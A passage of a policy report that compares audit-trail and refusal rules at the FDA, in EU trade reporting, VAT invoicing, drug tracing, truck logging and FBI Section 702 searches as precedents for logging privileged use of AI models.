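The agency also chose not to enforce any of Part 11 for systems that were running before 20 August 1997, as long as they met the predicate rules and were fit for their purpose. For other systems, it kept enforcing the access limits and signature requirements, and it enforced the predicate rules for all systems. The FDA would not act against the chemist's company just for lacking the audit trail that Part 11 requires, but it could act under the manufacturing rules if her 0.12% result disappeared.

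The 2003 guidance also narrowed the regulation's scope. A company that prints its computer-generated records and relies on the paper copies generally falls outside Part 11. It may still be covered if it officially relies on paper but works from the electronic version.

The FDA expected to rewrite Part 11 after its review, but it had not done so by August 2026. The audit-trail requirement was still in the regulation, and the FDA still listed the 2003 guidance as final. Its 2018 guidance on data integrity described the review, 15 years after it began, as pending.

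FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) repeats the agency's 2003 policy on audit trails, but it also states that audit trails "must capture" every change to a record, who made it and when. It advises companies to protect the trails from being disabled. The guidance probably means that the FDA expects audit trails in clinical trials but still doesn't intend to punish a company merely for breaking Part 11's audit-trail requirement.

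The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the government's rulemaking agenda of 3 July 2026 includes a proposal to update Part 11. But agencies often miss the dates on these agendas, sometimes by several years (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*).

The FDA used a guidance document to suspend enforcement of an audit-trail requirement without amending the regulation. The suspension was meant to apply "while the re-examination of part 11 is under way", but it lasted longer than that phrase could reasonably mean. Enforcement of an AI logging law could be suspended in the same way.

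### What the FDA can refuse

The FDA has kept much stronger powers over drugs and the data behind them. A company seeking approval based on a clinical trial must be able to support the trial's results. During an inspection, the FDA may ask for everything needed to reconstruct the trial, including audit trails. If the company ran the trial outside the United States without going through the FDA's usual permission process, it must ensure that the data are credible and accurate, or they can't support an approval.

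Part 11 itself also includes a simple form of refusal. The FDA lists the types of document it accepts electronically and the offices that can receive them. If a company sends an electronic file to an office that isn't on the list, the file has no official status without a paper version. This resembles a browser's check, but it covers a document's format rather than the completeness of its contents.

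If an inspection finds serious problems at a factory, the FDA may withhold approval of any new application that names the factory as a manufacturer. The agency's drug reviewers and inspectors work in different offices, which coordinate under a formal agreement. Akin Gump's *Eye on FDA* (2026) reports that a new version of the agreement took effect on 21 October 2026 and covers inspections before and after approval.

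The FDA can also issue import alerts against foreign factories. Import Alert 66-40 covers factories that do not follow good manufacturing practice, while 99-32 covers those that refuse an inspection, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Divi's Labs' Vizag plant banned from shipping to US* (2017). Officials can hold a shipment under 66-40 without examining it, as Medical Dialogues' *USFDA to lift import alert on Visakhapatnam unit* explains.

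Refusing to show records can make a drug unsaleable. The FDA may treat drugs as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection. This is stronger than the adverse inference a court might draw from a missing log because it doesn't require an injured patient or a lawsuit, although an investigator must first have asked for the record.

### Divi's Laboratories and the day before the inspection

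Divi's Laboratories is an Indian company that makes active ingredients for medicines. FDA investigators inspected its Unit II factory, near Visakhapatnam, from 29 November to 6 December 2016. The agency described their findings in a warning letter, *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II)* (2017).

The company had switched on the audit trail on some of the factory's systems only the day before the inspection. The timing suggests that it knew the investigators were coming. Those trails could show only changes made from 28 November onward. The company also had no procedure for its quality staff to review the trails.

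The investigators had good reason to want the earlier history. The laboratory used liquid chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and displays each one as a peak on a graph. The software measures the area under each peak to calculate the amount of that component. Divi's had set the software to ignore peaks during four periods of an impurity test, so if an impurity emerged in one of them, the software would leave it out of the result. The FDA found no scientific justification for the setting and wrote that it could mask impurities.

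When the investigators asked for the audit trails of all the chromatography systems used to test drugs for the US market, Divi's gave them Excel spreadsheets. These had highlighting, inconsistent date formats and no timestamps, so they were evidently not direct exports from the software. The investigators and their supervisor explained this at least twice and asked for the originals. Divi's said it could not provide them and gave no reasonable explanation. When told that this would be recorded as a refusal, the company acknowledged that it was refusing. The investigators also found at least one of the requested records shredded in the trash.

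The substitute spreadsheets lacked timestamps and mixed date formats. A more careful forgery might have been harder for the investigators to spot, because they had no outside copy of the audit trails to compare with the company's version.

On 20 March 2017, 104 days after the inspection ended, the FDA placed the factory on both import alerts. By the next morning the company's shares had fallen 18%, according to Business Standard (2017). In a call with investors a week later, Divi's Laboratories (2017) described the ban as a surprise because it had expected a warning letter first. The FDA issued that letter on 13 April, threatening to withhold new approvals and keep refusing the factory's products until the company had corrected every problem.

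The warning letter doesn't mention Part 11. The FDA relied on the general duty to follow good manufacturing practice and on Divi's refusal to hand over records, so its 2003 enforcement discretion did not protect the company.

The new audit trails could not restore the missing history, so the FDA asked for other evidence. It wanted updated analyses of every batch that had not expired, a full investigation of the inaccurate data, and interviews with current and former employees. It also asked whether the people responsible could still influence the factory's data. A drug maker may still have samples or raw test data to re-examine, but an unlogged conversation with an AI model may leave no comparable evidence.

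### How the import ban ended

The FDA exempted ten products from the ban on the day it began, including ingredients for the epilepsy drugs levetiracetam and lamotrigine and the painkiller naproxen. Company officials told EximGuru (2017) that the agency exempted 11 more the following month.

Divi's said the exemptions reflected the FDA's assessment of possible drug shortages. The factory's direct and indirect sales to the United States were about 22–23% of the company's total sales. Even before the second round of exemptions, Divi's estimated that the ban would affect less than about 5% of total sales. By that estimate, more than three-quarters of the factory's US business could continue. It continued under closer supervision, because the FDA required a third party to verify the exempt products, apparently batch by batch.

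In July the FDA lifted the alert for refusing an inspection, and in September it inspected the factory again. In BloombergQuint's *Import Alert Against Divi's Laboratories May Be More Than Just 'Procedural'* (2017), Amit Rajan, the head of another drug company, called the new findings exact repeats of those from 2016 and was particularly struck by one about data integrity and falsification. But Rajan was an outside observer, and in its close-out letter of 7 November, also titled *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II)* (2017), the FDA wrote that the company appeared to have addressed the problems. It removed the remaining import alert on 14 November, according to Business Standard's *USFDA lifts import alert on Divi's Labs' Vishakhapatnam unit* (2017), nearly eight months after imposing it.

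The ban had some effect on Divi's practices. The company hired consultants, turned on the audit trails for all its chromatography systems and wrote procedures for reviewing them, although it had promised some of these changes in December, before the ban. Business Standard's *USFDA lifts import alert on Divi's Vizag plant* (2017) reported no significant losses from the ban and attributed this to the exemptions. The fall in the share price may have worried the company's owners more than the lost sales did.

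### Where the FDA's refusal binds

The FDA comes closest to meeting the five conditions from the browser case when it decides whether to approve a new drug. The maker cannot legally sell the drug in the United States without approval, and the FDA can inspect the factory and the data before it decides. The maker will probably want approval for other drugs later, so it has a continuing reason to keep the agency's trust.

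The FDA has less control over a drug that is already on sale. It doesn't read the records of each batch before the batch leaves the factory. Instead, the company's quality unit must evaluate the test data before releasing a batch. The quality unit can refuse to release a batch, but it is part of the company it is supposed to restrain. At Divi's, investigators asked for records of laboratory work done at the quality unit's request and received only some of them.

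The FDA sees these records only during an inspection. The chairman of Divi's said that six inspections of Unit II had produced minor observations or none. One of them, in February 2016, concerned a single product. If the audit trails were off until late November, some were probably off during that visit too, which would mean the inspectors either missed the problem or did not look for it. Even thorough investigators spend only a few days at a factory and depend on its staff for much of what they see.

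Once a factory is on an import alert, holding its shipments is fairly automatic, but the FDA must first decide to put it there. That decision took more than three months for Divi's, and the agency then had to consider which medicines American patients could do without. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, but it cannot ignore the patients who need their drugs. When Chrome refuses to load a website, the visitor can usually find another one, while a patient with epilepsy may have no other source of the same drug.

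The FDA and its drug suppliers therefore need each other, and the largest suppliers are the hardest to refuse. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if hospitals or the armed forces came to rely on one company's models. The third-party checks at Divi's suggest a partial answer, since the FDA could keep essential products available while requiring someone outside the company to check each batch.

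A company refused by the FDA can also sell elsewhere. Divi's did about 40% of its business in Europe, under separate approvals that the American ban did not remove. An AI company's leaders would not need another market, because they could keep using the model internally, as they could after a withdrawal under the EU AI Act. A regulator could refuse to approve the company's next product until it proved that it logged internal use. That might persuade a company to log if it wants to keep selling, but like any market-entry check, it could not ensure that the logging continued after approval.

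## Laws that forbid accepting an unrecorded transaction

The FDA needed more than three months to ban the Divi's factory because officials had to weigh the evidence and decide. Several other laws don't wait for an official's decision, and instead order a firm that deals with the user, such as a broker or a wholesaler, to refuse the transaction unless it first sees a record or an identifier. These laws show that a statute can make a firm responsible for refusing unrecorded transactions, though some firms do this much more reliably than others.

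### Why a third party would refuse

The legal theory behind such laws comes from Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). He defines a gatekeeper as a private party who can disrupt others' misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, a fraudulent company cannot easily sell shares to the public without audited accounts, so an auditor can stop the sale by declining to sign them.

Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable. First, the misconduct must be serious, and the penalties available in practice must be too weak to deter it. Second, private parties must not have enough reason of their own to block it. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or who else he could turn to. Fourth, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. The third condition is usually the hardest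 to meet, and it largely overlaps with three of the five conditions from the browser case: need, independence and no way round.

Suppose a client would gain €100,000 from an unrecorded trade, and his broker would earn a €200 commission. If a regulator discovers one such trade in a hundred, a €50,000 fine costs an average of €500 per trade. That would not deter the client, but it is more than twice the broker's commission. A law that forbids the broker to accept the trade still relies on a penalty after the fact, but the penalty falls on someone with much less to gain.

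The client could get around this by offering the broker €10,000 to leave the trade unrecorded, or by searching for a broker willing to take the risk. He can still make the trade if 499 brokers refuse and one agrees.

Gatekeepers may also be reluctant to upset the people who pay them. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that law firms, investment banks and accountants depend financially on the clients they have to monitor. He discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules, that would require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator early and give them immunity in return. Tuch favours the idea but finds the immunity hard to calibrate, because broad immunity gives a bank that has reported its client less reason to keep checking, while narrow immunity leaves the bank with a reporting burden on top of its existing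 liability.

A rule about missing records avoids some of this difficulty because the broker only has to check whether a code is missing, without judging whether anything is suspicious. Software can do this check, and an important client will find it harder to get an exception from software than from a partner at a law firm.

Gatekeepers inside the wrongdoer's company are less dependable. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a later review of research on corporate liability, notes that making a firm pay may deter little when its top managers commit misconduct for their own benefit, particularly if the firm is heading for bankruptcy and they have no future there to protect. An executive about to take over a government would be in a similar position. The review also describes Jennifer Arlen's argument that a firm may monitor its staff too little if the information it gathers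 could make it liable. An AI company might keep poor logs of its executives' activities for the same reason. Both arguments favour a gatekeeper outside the company.

### No LEI, no trade

A legal entity identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code that identifies a company, fund or other organisation in a public database. Since January 2018, MiFID II, a package of EU financial law, has required EU investment firms to obtain this code from an eligible client before carrying out any reportable trade for it. The rule applies wherever the client is based, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

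Suppose a Brazilian coffee company asks a broker in Frankfurt to buy shares on a Monday. The broker asks for the company's code and looks it up in the database. If the company has no code, the broker must decline. Otherwise, the broker buys the shares and must report the trade, with the code, by the end of Tuesday.

The regulator's software then checks that the trade date is not earlier than the date the client first registered its code, as the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen explains in *Esma publishes new information regarding the LEI requirements under MiFIR* (2018). If the coffee company registered on Wednesday, the report of Monday's trade would fail. A broker that trades before the client registers therefore has to file a report that the software rejects, give a false date or file nothing.

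ESMA postponed the requirement to refuse trades for clients without a code by six months after learning that many clients still had none. It granted this reprieve two weeks before the rules took effect, according to McDowell in *MiFID II LEI grace period to end on 2 July*. During those six months, a broker could trade for a client without a code if it first collected the documents needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. It then had to apply immediately and report the trade once the code arrived. National regulators changed their software to accept codes issued after the trade.

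The reprieve ended on 2 July 2018, as planned. ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) cited a significant increase in the number of clients and issuers with codes. The number of codes worldwide had doubled from 550,000 in August 2017 to 1,097,000 in February 2018, according to a speech in Markets Media's *ESMA's Verena Ross* (2018). In the three months before the rule took effect, organisations issued more than 100,000 codes a month, up from an average of 5,600 a month in 2016. Ross, then ESMA's executive director, added that the disruption some firms had feared had not happened.

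She was assessing her own agency's rule, and the totals include codes that organisations obtained for other reasons. But the surge came just before the deadline and is hard to explain without the rule. A code was cheap, and a client without one risked losing access to European markets. The reprieve probably also helped, since it left clients with a simple way to comply. Unlike the FDA's suspension of its audit-trail rule, the reprieve had conditions and an end date.

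The LEI rule checks only the client's identity, so a broker that has seen a valid code can still fail to report the trade, and the trade stands. The regulator then has to find out that the report is missing and impose a penalty, as it would with the Consolidated Audit Trail. Similarly, an AI company that made every employee log in before using a model would know who was asking, but it could not tell from the login whether the question had been recorded.

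It would still be useful to know who made each AI request. ESMA expects transaction reports to identify the person who made the investment decision and those responsible for carrying it out. The EU AI Act's general logging duty does not require logs to identify the people involved.

### Invoices that need the tax authority's approval

Some value added tax (VAT) laws make a transaction's legal effect depend on its record. A business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it has paid on its purchases, and sends the difference to the government. A dishonest business can therefore reduce its bill with invoices for purchases it never made. COST (2024), a study from an American business tax group, describes fraud involving these deductions as the main reason VAT countries have adopted electronic invoicing.

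According to Waseem (2025), more than 40 countries now require firms to report details of individual transactions. In some, the tax authority receives the data after the sale, while in others it must approve each invoice first, which tax specialists call clearance. Under clearance, according to the trade site VATupdate (2026), the seller sends the invoice data to a government platform, which checks it and returns an approval code or a digital signature. The seller may deliver the invoice to the customer only after receiving this approval. An invoice without approval has no legal force for VAT claims or bookkeeping.

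The approval code is the closest match in these laws to a log receipt, and customers check for it as browsers check for log receipts. Suppose a furniture maker buys timber for 10 million shillings plus 18% VAT. If the timber merchant's invoice has no approval code, the furniture maker can't deduct the 1.8 million shillings of tax. It therefore has a strong reason to withhold payment until it receives a valid invoice, even without an inspector. The code is better than a certificate log's receipt in one respect, because the tax authority already has the data when it issues the code, while the receipt is only a promise that the log will publish an entry later.

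Some evidence of the effects comes from Uganda, where the electronic invoicing system sends the details of a sale to the tax authority in real time and returns a number for the invoice. *The Panopticon Taxman* examines a policy change that exposed some VAT-registered firms to stricter enforcement of the invoicing rule. It compares them with other firms, weighted so that the two groups had followed similar trends before the change. The firms under stricter enforcement cut their reported purchases by 43%, and the VAT they reported owing rose by nearly 150%. The effects appeared to grow over time.

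The second figure is much larger than the first, which is plausible for a firm with thin margins. A firm that reports sales of 100 million shillings and purchases of 78 million owes 18% VAT on the difference of 22 million, or about 4 million. If its reported purchases fall by 43% to about 44.5 million and its sales stay the same, it owes about 10 million, roughly 150% more.

Many of the missing purchases were probably false claims that firms no longer dared to make. Others may have been genuine purchases from suppliers who did not issue electronic invoices, in which case the rule penalized honest buyers for their suppliers' failure. The study also does not separate the effect of refusing unapproved invoices from that of giving the tax authority better data. In Rwanda, most of the improvement after firms adopted electronic invoicing came from more effective audits, so refusal may explain only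 part of the improvement in Uganda.

Matching the buyer's and seller's records of a sale also helps. ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, attributes a 14% rise in China's VAT revenue to automatic invoice matching, which reduced false deductions. As with the Consolidated Audit Trail, each firm's report can be checked against another's.

Firms have found ways around these rules. When Ethiopia made shops use electronic sales registers, the shops reported higher sales but raised their reported costs by even more, according to ICTD. The registers recorded only sales, so evasion moved to costs. An approval code has a related weakness, because it proves that someone sent the invoice data but not that the timber exists.

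Cash sales to consumers are even harder to control. A homeowner who hires a plumber cannot deduct VAT, so she has no use for a valid invoice, and both of them save money if they skip the invoice and the tax. Some governments give consumers a reason to ask for receipts by making them lottery tickets. An executive's use of her own company's model resembles a cash sale because nobody involved needs a record of it.

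Clearance is also expensive for small sellers, which need suitable software and a reliable connection. ICTD reports researchers' concern that small firms' compliance costs could grow faster than their productivity. And if the government's platform fails, businesses cannot issue invoices unless the law provides a fallback. Brazil lets sellers issue them in a contingency mode during an outage and transmit the data afterwards. This kind of fallback has to be narrow, or sellers could falsely claim an outage to avoid the check.

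### Drug shipments without tracing data

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 also requires buyers to refuse undocumented medicines, in order to keep counterfeit and stolen ones out of pharmacies. Under *§ 360eee–1* of the U.S. Code, a wholesaler may "not accept ownership" of a product unless the previous owner provides tracing data before or at the time of the sale. Repackagers and pharmacies have similar duties. The data include the drug's name and strength, the number of containers, the lot number, the date, and the names and addresses of the buyer and seller. The seller must also state that it is authorised to trade and did not knowingly ship a suspect product.

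A counterfeiter could also make that statement. The buyer refuses packages that come without the paperwork but doesn't have to check every package with the manufacturer. If a pharmacy suspects a batch, it must verify the identifiers on at least three packages or 10% of them, whichever is greater, so it would check 20 packages out of 200. The manufacturer then normally has 24 hours to say whether an identifier matches one it assigned. Even this check could miss a fake package with an identifier copied from a genuine one.

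Congress scheduled stronger tracing to begin on 27 November 2023, ten years after the law passed. Trading partners would exchange the data electronically, with an identifier for every package. Sellers no longer had to pass on a product's full transaction history from that day, because the new systems were supposed to let investigators reconstruct it.

The FDA has since postponed the stronger requirements several times. The FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024) describes a first one-year "stabilization period", to November 2024. The agency then exempted firms that had connected their systems, or had documented their efforts to do so, but still had trouble exchanging data. According to the FDA's *Waivers and Exemptions Beyond the Stabilization Period*, this exemption lasted until May 2025 for manufacturers and repackagers, August for wholesalers and November for larger pharmacies.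 The FDA wanted to avoid interrupting patients' supply of medicines, which was also why it had exempted some of Divi's products.

Small pharmacies had until November 2026 to comply, and in August 2026 the FDA gave them another year. The latest exemption covers pharmacies whose owner has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. According to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, these pharmacies do not have to tell the agency that they are using the exemption. The FDA therefore may not know how many do. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* adds that the exemption can also cover companies that trade with these pharmacies.

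Congress foresaw that small pharmacies might struggle, so it told the FDA to commission an independent study, due by May 2022, of whether they could afford and operate the technology. More than four years after that deadline, the FDA was still collecting survey responses for the study. Over 500 small dispensers responded, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) by NCPA, the association of independent pharmacies.

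Despite the exemptions, small pharmacies must still deal only with authorised partners, investigate suspect products and have access to transaction data. The stronger check will not apply to them until 14 years after Congress passed the law, or later if the FDA postpones it again. Google could add a check to Chrome and send it to every user, whereas drug tracing needs thousands of separate businesses to buy compatible software. There are few frontier AI companies, so a check on their models should be quicker to introduce.

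### Truck drivers without an electronic log

US truck drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. Up to 20% of crashes involving buses and large trucks may involve tired drivers, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. The federal trucking regulator, FMCSA, ordered most drivers to switch to devices that connect to the engine and record driving time automatically, in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015).

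The mandate took effect in December 2017. Inspectors concentrated on education until 1 April 2018, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. After that date they could order a driver without a logging device off the road, normally for ten hours. A truck will start without the device, so inspectors can stop only the drivers they encounter, after the journey has begun.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the mandate's effects using data from about four million roadside inspections. In EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), they reported that the most serious violations of the hours rules fell by roughly 36% shortly after the mandate began, and by more than 50% once strict enforcement started. Part of the second drop may reflect drivers getting used to the devices, but the timing suggests that the threat of losing ten hours of work had an effect.

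Crashes did not fall after the mandate took effect. Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that the government had predicted it would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Accidents among small carriers and independent drivers rose relative to those among large carriers, many of which already used such devices. The researchers suggest that drivers, who usually earn by the mile, began speeding to cover more distance in the hours the device allowed them. Overdrive's *Study* (2022) reports that the later version of the research linked the mandate to more speeding.

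These results come from comparisons between groups of carriers, so other changes in the industry could explain some of the difference. They still show that a law can greatly improve compliance with a recorded limit without achieving the limit's purpose. If AI companies logged only requests to their most capable model, an insider might likewise move the sensitive parts of her work to a weaker, unlogged model.

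The inspector also has to trust the device. Under the 2015 rule, manufacturers certified their own products, and the regulator listed those products without testing them first. A manufacturer could therefore sell a device that let a carrier alter its drivers' hours, and an inspector would see what looked like a valid log. The regulator has removed many devices from its list after finding problems, and in December 2025 it announced stricter vetting. A log receipt from an AI company's own software would have the same weakness unless someone outside the company had tested the software.

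### The four laws compared

The table shows how each refusal works. Only clearance invoicing denies a transaction legal effect unless there is proof that the authority holds the record.

| Law | Who refuses | What proof | When | Who bears the cost | Known way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trader identifiers | Investment firm | The client's LEI | Before the trade | Clients, who pay for the code, and firms that turn away business | Trading for an identified client without reporting the trade |
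| Clearance invoicing | Business customer, who would lose the VAT deduction | The tax authority's approval code | Before the invoice takes effect | Sellers, especially small ones | Cash sales without an invoice, and approved invoices for false sales |
| US drug tracing | Wholesaler, repackager or pharmacy | The seller's tracing data and statement | Before or at the transfer of ownership | Firms in the supply chain, and patients if medicines arrive late | False data from the seller, or a copied package identifier |
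| US truck logs | Roadside inspector | The driver's electronic hours log | During the journey, if an inspector stops the truck | Drivers and carriers | Avoiding inspection, or using a device that allows tampering |

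## When the government must log its own staff

When a government keeps records of its own officials' actions, the person who checks a record often has the same boss as the person who made it. A drug wholesaler, by contrast, can turn away undocumented medicine because the wholesaler is independent of the seller.

The closest precedent for logging privileged access to AI is the US law on how FBI staff search intercepted messages. The staff have a tool that the public can't use, and the law requires a record of every search for an American. That record has also failed in a way that an AI company's log could.

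### Searching for Americans in foreign intelligence

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies may collect her messages too. The FBI receives a small part of the collection, covering 3.67% of the targets in 2024, and its staff can search that part by name, phone number or email address. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the history of these searches.

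A search must be for foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and be no broader than necessary. Suppose an agent learns that a suspected foreign spy has been phoning an engineer in Ohio. The agent may search for the engineer's number, but not for the numbers of everyone at her company.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the FBI's search rules each year, found in 2018 that repeated violations had put the FBI's practice in conflict with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI also kept no adequate record of agents' reasons for their searches, although the other three agencies with access to such data required a written reason. In 2019 the FBI began to require a reason but let agents pick one from a menu. The violations that the Justice Department reported in 2020 and 2021 included searches for people arrested during protests,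 for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

### Defaults, reasons and approvals

Until 2021, the FBI's software searched Section 702 data automatically unless the agent opted out. Many agents therefore broke the rules unknowingly while searching other databases. In June and August 2021, the FBI changed two of its systems so that agents had to opt in.

That autumn the FBI replaced the menu with a blank text field. Agents had to explain the facts behind a search for an American before viewing the results. Some found ways to read the results without filling in the field, so in September 2023 the FBI began requiring the explanation before the software runs the search.

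Batch searches needed a separate control because one bad decision could launch thousands of them. From June 2021 a batch of 100 or more searches needed approval from an FBI lawyer, and from September 2023 every batch did. In March 2022 the FBI began requiring its deputy director's approval for searches about politicians, candidates, political organisations and journalists.

Congress wrote most of these controls into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act also required a lawyer or supervisor to approve every search for an American, with an exception for threats to life, and required the Justice Department to audit each search within 180 days.

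Some of these controls stop a search before it runs. If an agent labels a search as being for an American, the software won't run it until he enters his reason, the approver's name and the date of approval. If he states that he wants only evidence of a crime, a purpose the law now mostly forbids, the software blocks the search. Even when a lawyer approves an exception, technical staff have to run the search for the agent.

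Unlike a browser, which verifies a signature, the FBI's software relies on what the agent enters. The approval forms are outside the main system, which is too old to incorporate them, so the software probably can't check whether an approval is real. It also relies on the agent to label the person correctly. The National Security Division, the part of the Justice Department that audits these searches, reviewed 10,667 searches that agents had labelled as foreign after the new law passed. It found that 64 of them were for Americans, and 57 of those had gone ahead without the required approval.

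### From three million searches to a few thousand

The official count of FBI searches for Americans fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2024. Each year in the table runs from December to November. The figures up to 2024 come from the Inspector General, and the last comes from an FBI letter to Congress reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

| Year | Reported searches for Americans | Change from previous year |
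|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

An older, often quoted figure for 2021 is 3.4 million. Just Security's critical analysis, *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, explains that the FBI later stopped counting repeat searches for the same term. An agent who searches for one email address five times adds five to the old total and one to the new. The change matters more for 2022, when it lowers the total from about 200,000 to 119,383. Comparing the old figure for 2022 with the new one for 2023 would give a fall of 71%, but the fall was 52% using the new method for both years.

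The 2021 total was also unusually high. In the first half of that year, agents ran very large batches in one investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure, and these batches made up the vast majority of the increase over 2020. The 2022 total was 96% below the 2021 peak and 86% below the 2020 total. The hacking case therefore explains much of the drop after 2021, but not why the 2022 total was so far below the total for 2020.

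The new default most likely explains the rest of the decline. The surveillance court compared the three months after the change with three months earlier in 2021, and called the change the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. The earlier period may have included some of the hacking batches, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the old software ran searches that agents never intended, and the new default stopped most of them. To that extent, the lower count reflects fewer accidental searches and is weak evidence of how often agents wanted to look at Americans' messages.

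The later falls have several possible causes. In September 2023 the FBI removed the data from one of its systems, and the 2024 law then added a form and an approval for each search. FBI staff also told the Inspector General about "audit fatigue" and said colleagues feared "FISA jail", their name for the consequences of a mistaken search. None of the agents and analysts interviewed said they were themselves reluctant to search. Neither the FBI nor its overseers has analysed the decline. Some witnesses worried that agents were skipping necessary searches and might miss a threat. But only 38% of searches returned any data in 2024 and 28% in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW, so an agent may reasonably decide that some aren't worth the paperwork.

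The share of audited searches that failed the legal standard is better evidence that the controls worked. It fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. But auditors could examine only the searches the software had recorded.

### The filter that left no record

In August 2024 the National Security Division learned of an "advanced filter function" in the FBI's main system. The division's lawyers have no access to that system and sometimes discover its problems by watching agents use it.

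Suppose an agent searched for a foreign company's email account and found messages to and from 300 people. The filter listed them, and the agent picked an American and read only her messages. The software recorded the first search, which he had labelled as foreign, but not his use of the filter. He therefore needed no approval and gave no reason, and auditors could not see that he had singled her out.

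An auditor who checked every log entry could not see the filter, just as they could not see the director's unlogged 101st use of a model. Nobody had to tamper with the log or intend to deceive anyone, because the system's designers hadn't treated filtering as a kind of search.

The National Security Division decided that each use of the filter was legally a search, and it reported its conclusions to the surveillance court in early 2025. The FBI switched the filter off, changed the software to record each use, and switched it back on later that year. The division had no past records to examine, so it could only estimate what agents had done. It reasoned that most uses would have met the legal standard if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed the results. That suggests the harm was limited, although grounds for searching a foreign company's account don't necessarily justify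 singling out one American who wrote to it.

The totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore incomplete. Earlier totals may be too, since it is unclear how long agents had been using the filter. Some agents may have used it in 2024 instead of making searches that needed approval. Part of the rise in 2025 may come from filter searches that the software had begun to count. There is no published evidence on either point.

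### Audit results and the case for a warrant

The Inspector General concluded in October 2025 that the reforms had substantially reduced violations. In the year from 20 April 2024, the National Security Division reviewed 9,089 searches, including repeats, that agents had labelled as being for Americans. It found 127 violations, which gives a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard, 37 failed only because of typing errors, while 18 lacked enough supporting facts. The Inspector General relied on the division's findings instead of checking searches independently, and declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

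The FBI has an internal auditing office as well, but it has been short of staff since it opened in 2020. Its national security audit unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. In 2025 the FBI eliminated the office's top position and placed the office under another division.

The Inspector General also asked the FBI to record every request for a politically sensitive search, including those the deputy director refuses. Paul Abbate, a former deputy director, said he had refused several, but the FBI had no record of them and couldn't give an example. It declined to start keeping such a record, arguing that this would use resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The Inspector General replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. The Inspector General's argument seems stronger, because without a record of refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the deputy director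 treats similar requests alike.

Just Security says the untracked filter leaves both the number of searches and the compliance rate unknown. It wants Congress to require a warrant, so that a judge decides whether an agent may read an American's messages. The government argues that this would overwhelm the courts. Just Security replies that, by the government's own count, the FBI now makes only a few thousand searches a year. Under most proposals, agents would need a warrant only if the person had been in contact with a target, which would cut applications by a further 62% to 98%.

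This is a good reply on workload, though it depends on a count that the same article describes as incomplete. Delay is another concern. Some requests to the deputy director have waited weeks or months, and a court might not be faster, although most proposals include exceptions for urgent threats. In 2024 a warrant amendment failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. A warrant requirement would let someone outside the executive branch refuse a search, but it would not have caught the filter unless the software had treated filtering as a search.

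### A lapsed law and an unpublished ruling

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had rejected a short extension the day before by 218 votes to 198, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection continues because the surveillance court authorised another year of it on 17 March. The duty to audit every search for an American was set to expire separately on 20 April 2026, but the Inspector General had urged the National Security Division to continue the audits anyway.

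By late November Congress had not renewed the law. The House passed a bill in April that would add monthly reviews of FBI searches and criminal penalties for knowing violations, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. The Senate voted against taking it up, and some lawmakers want to attach renewal to a larger bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* describes opposition from more than two dozen groups, which want reforms such as a warrant requirement.

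The court's March ruling is still secret. According to press reports relayed by IBTimes UK, the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons and records. The court reportedly ordered the government to rebuild the filters, and the Justice Department reportedly appealed. If those reports are right, the FBI's repair of one filter in 2025 did not solve the problem. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* claims that filters at the CIA and the National Security Agency were also left out of audits and the annual count, but it relies on press reports too.

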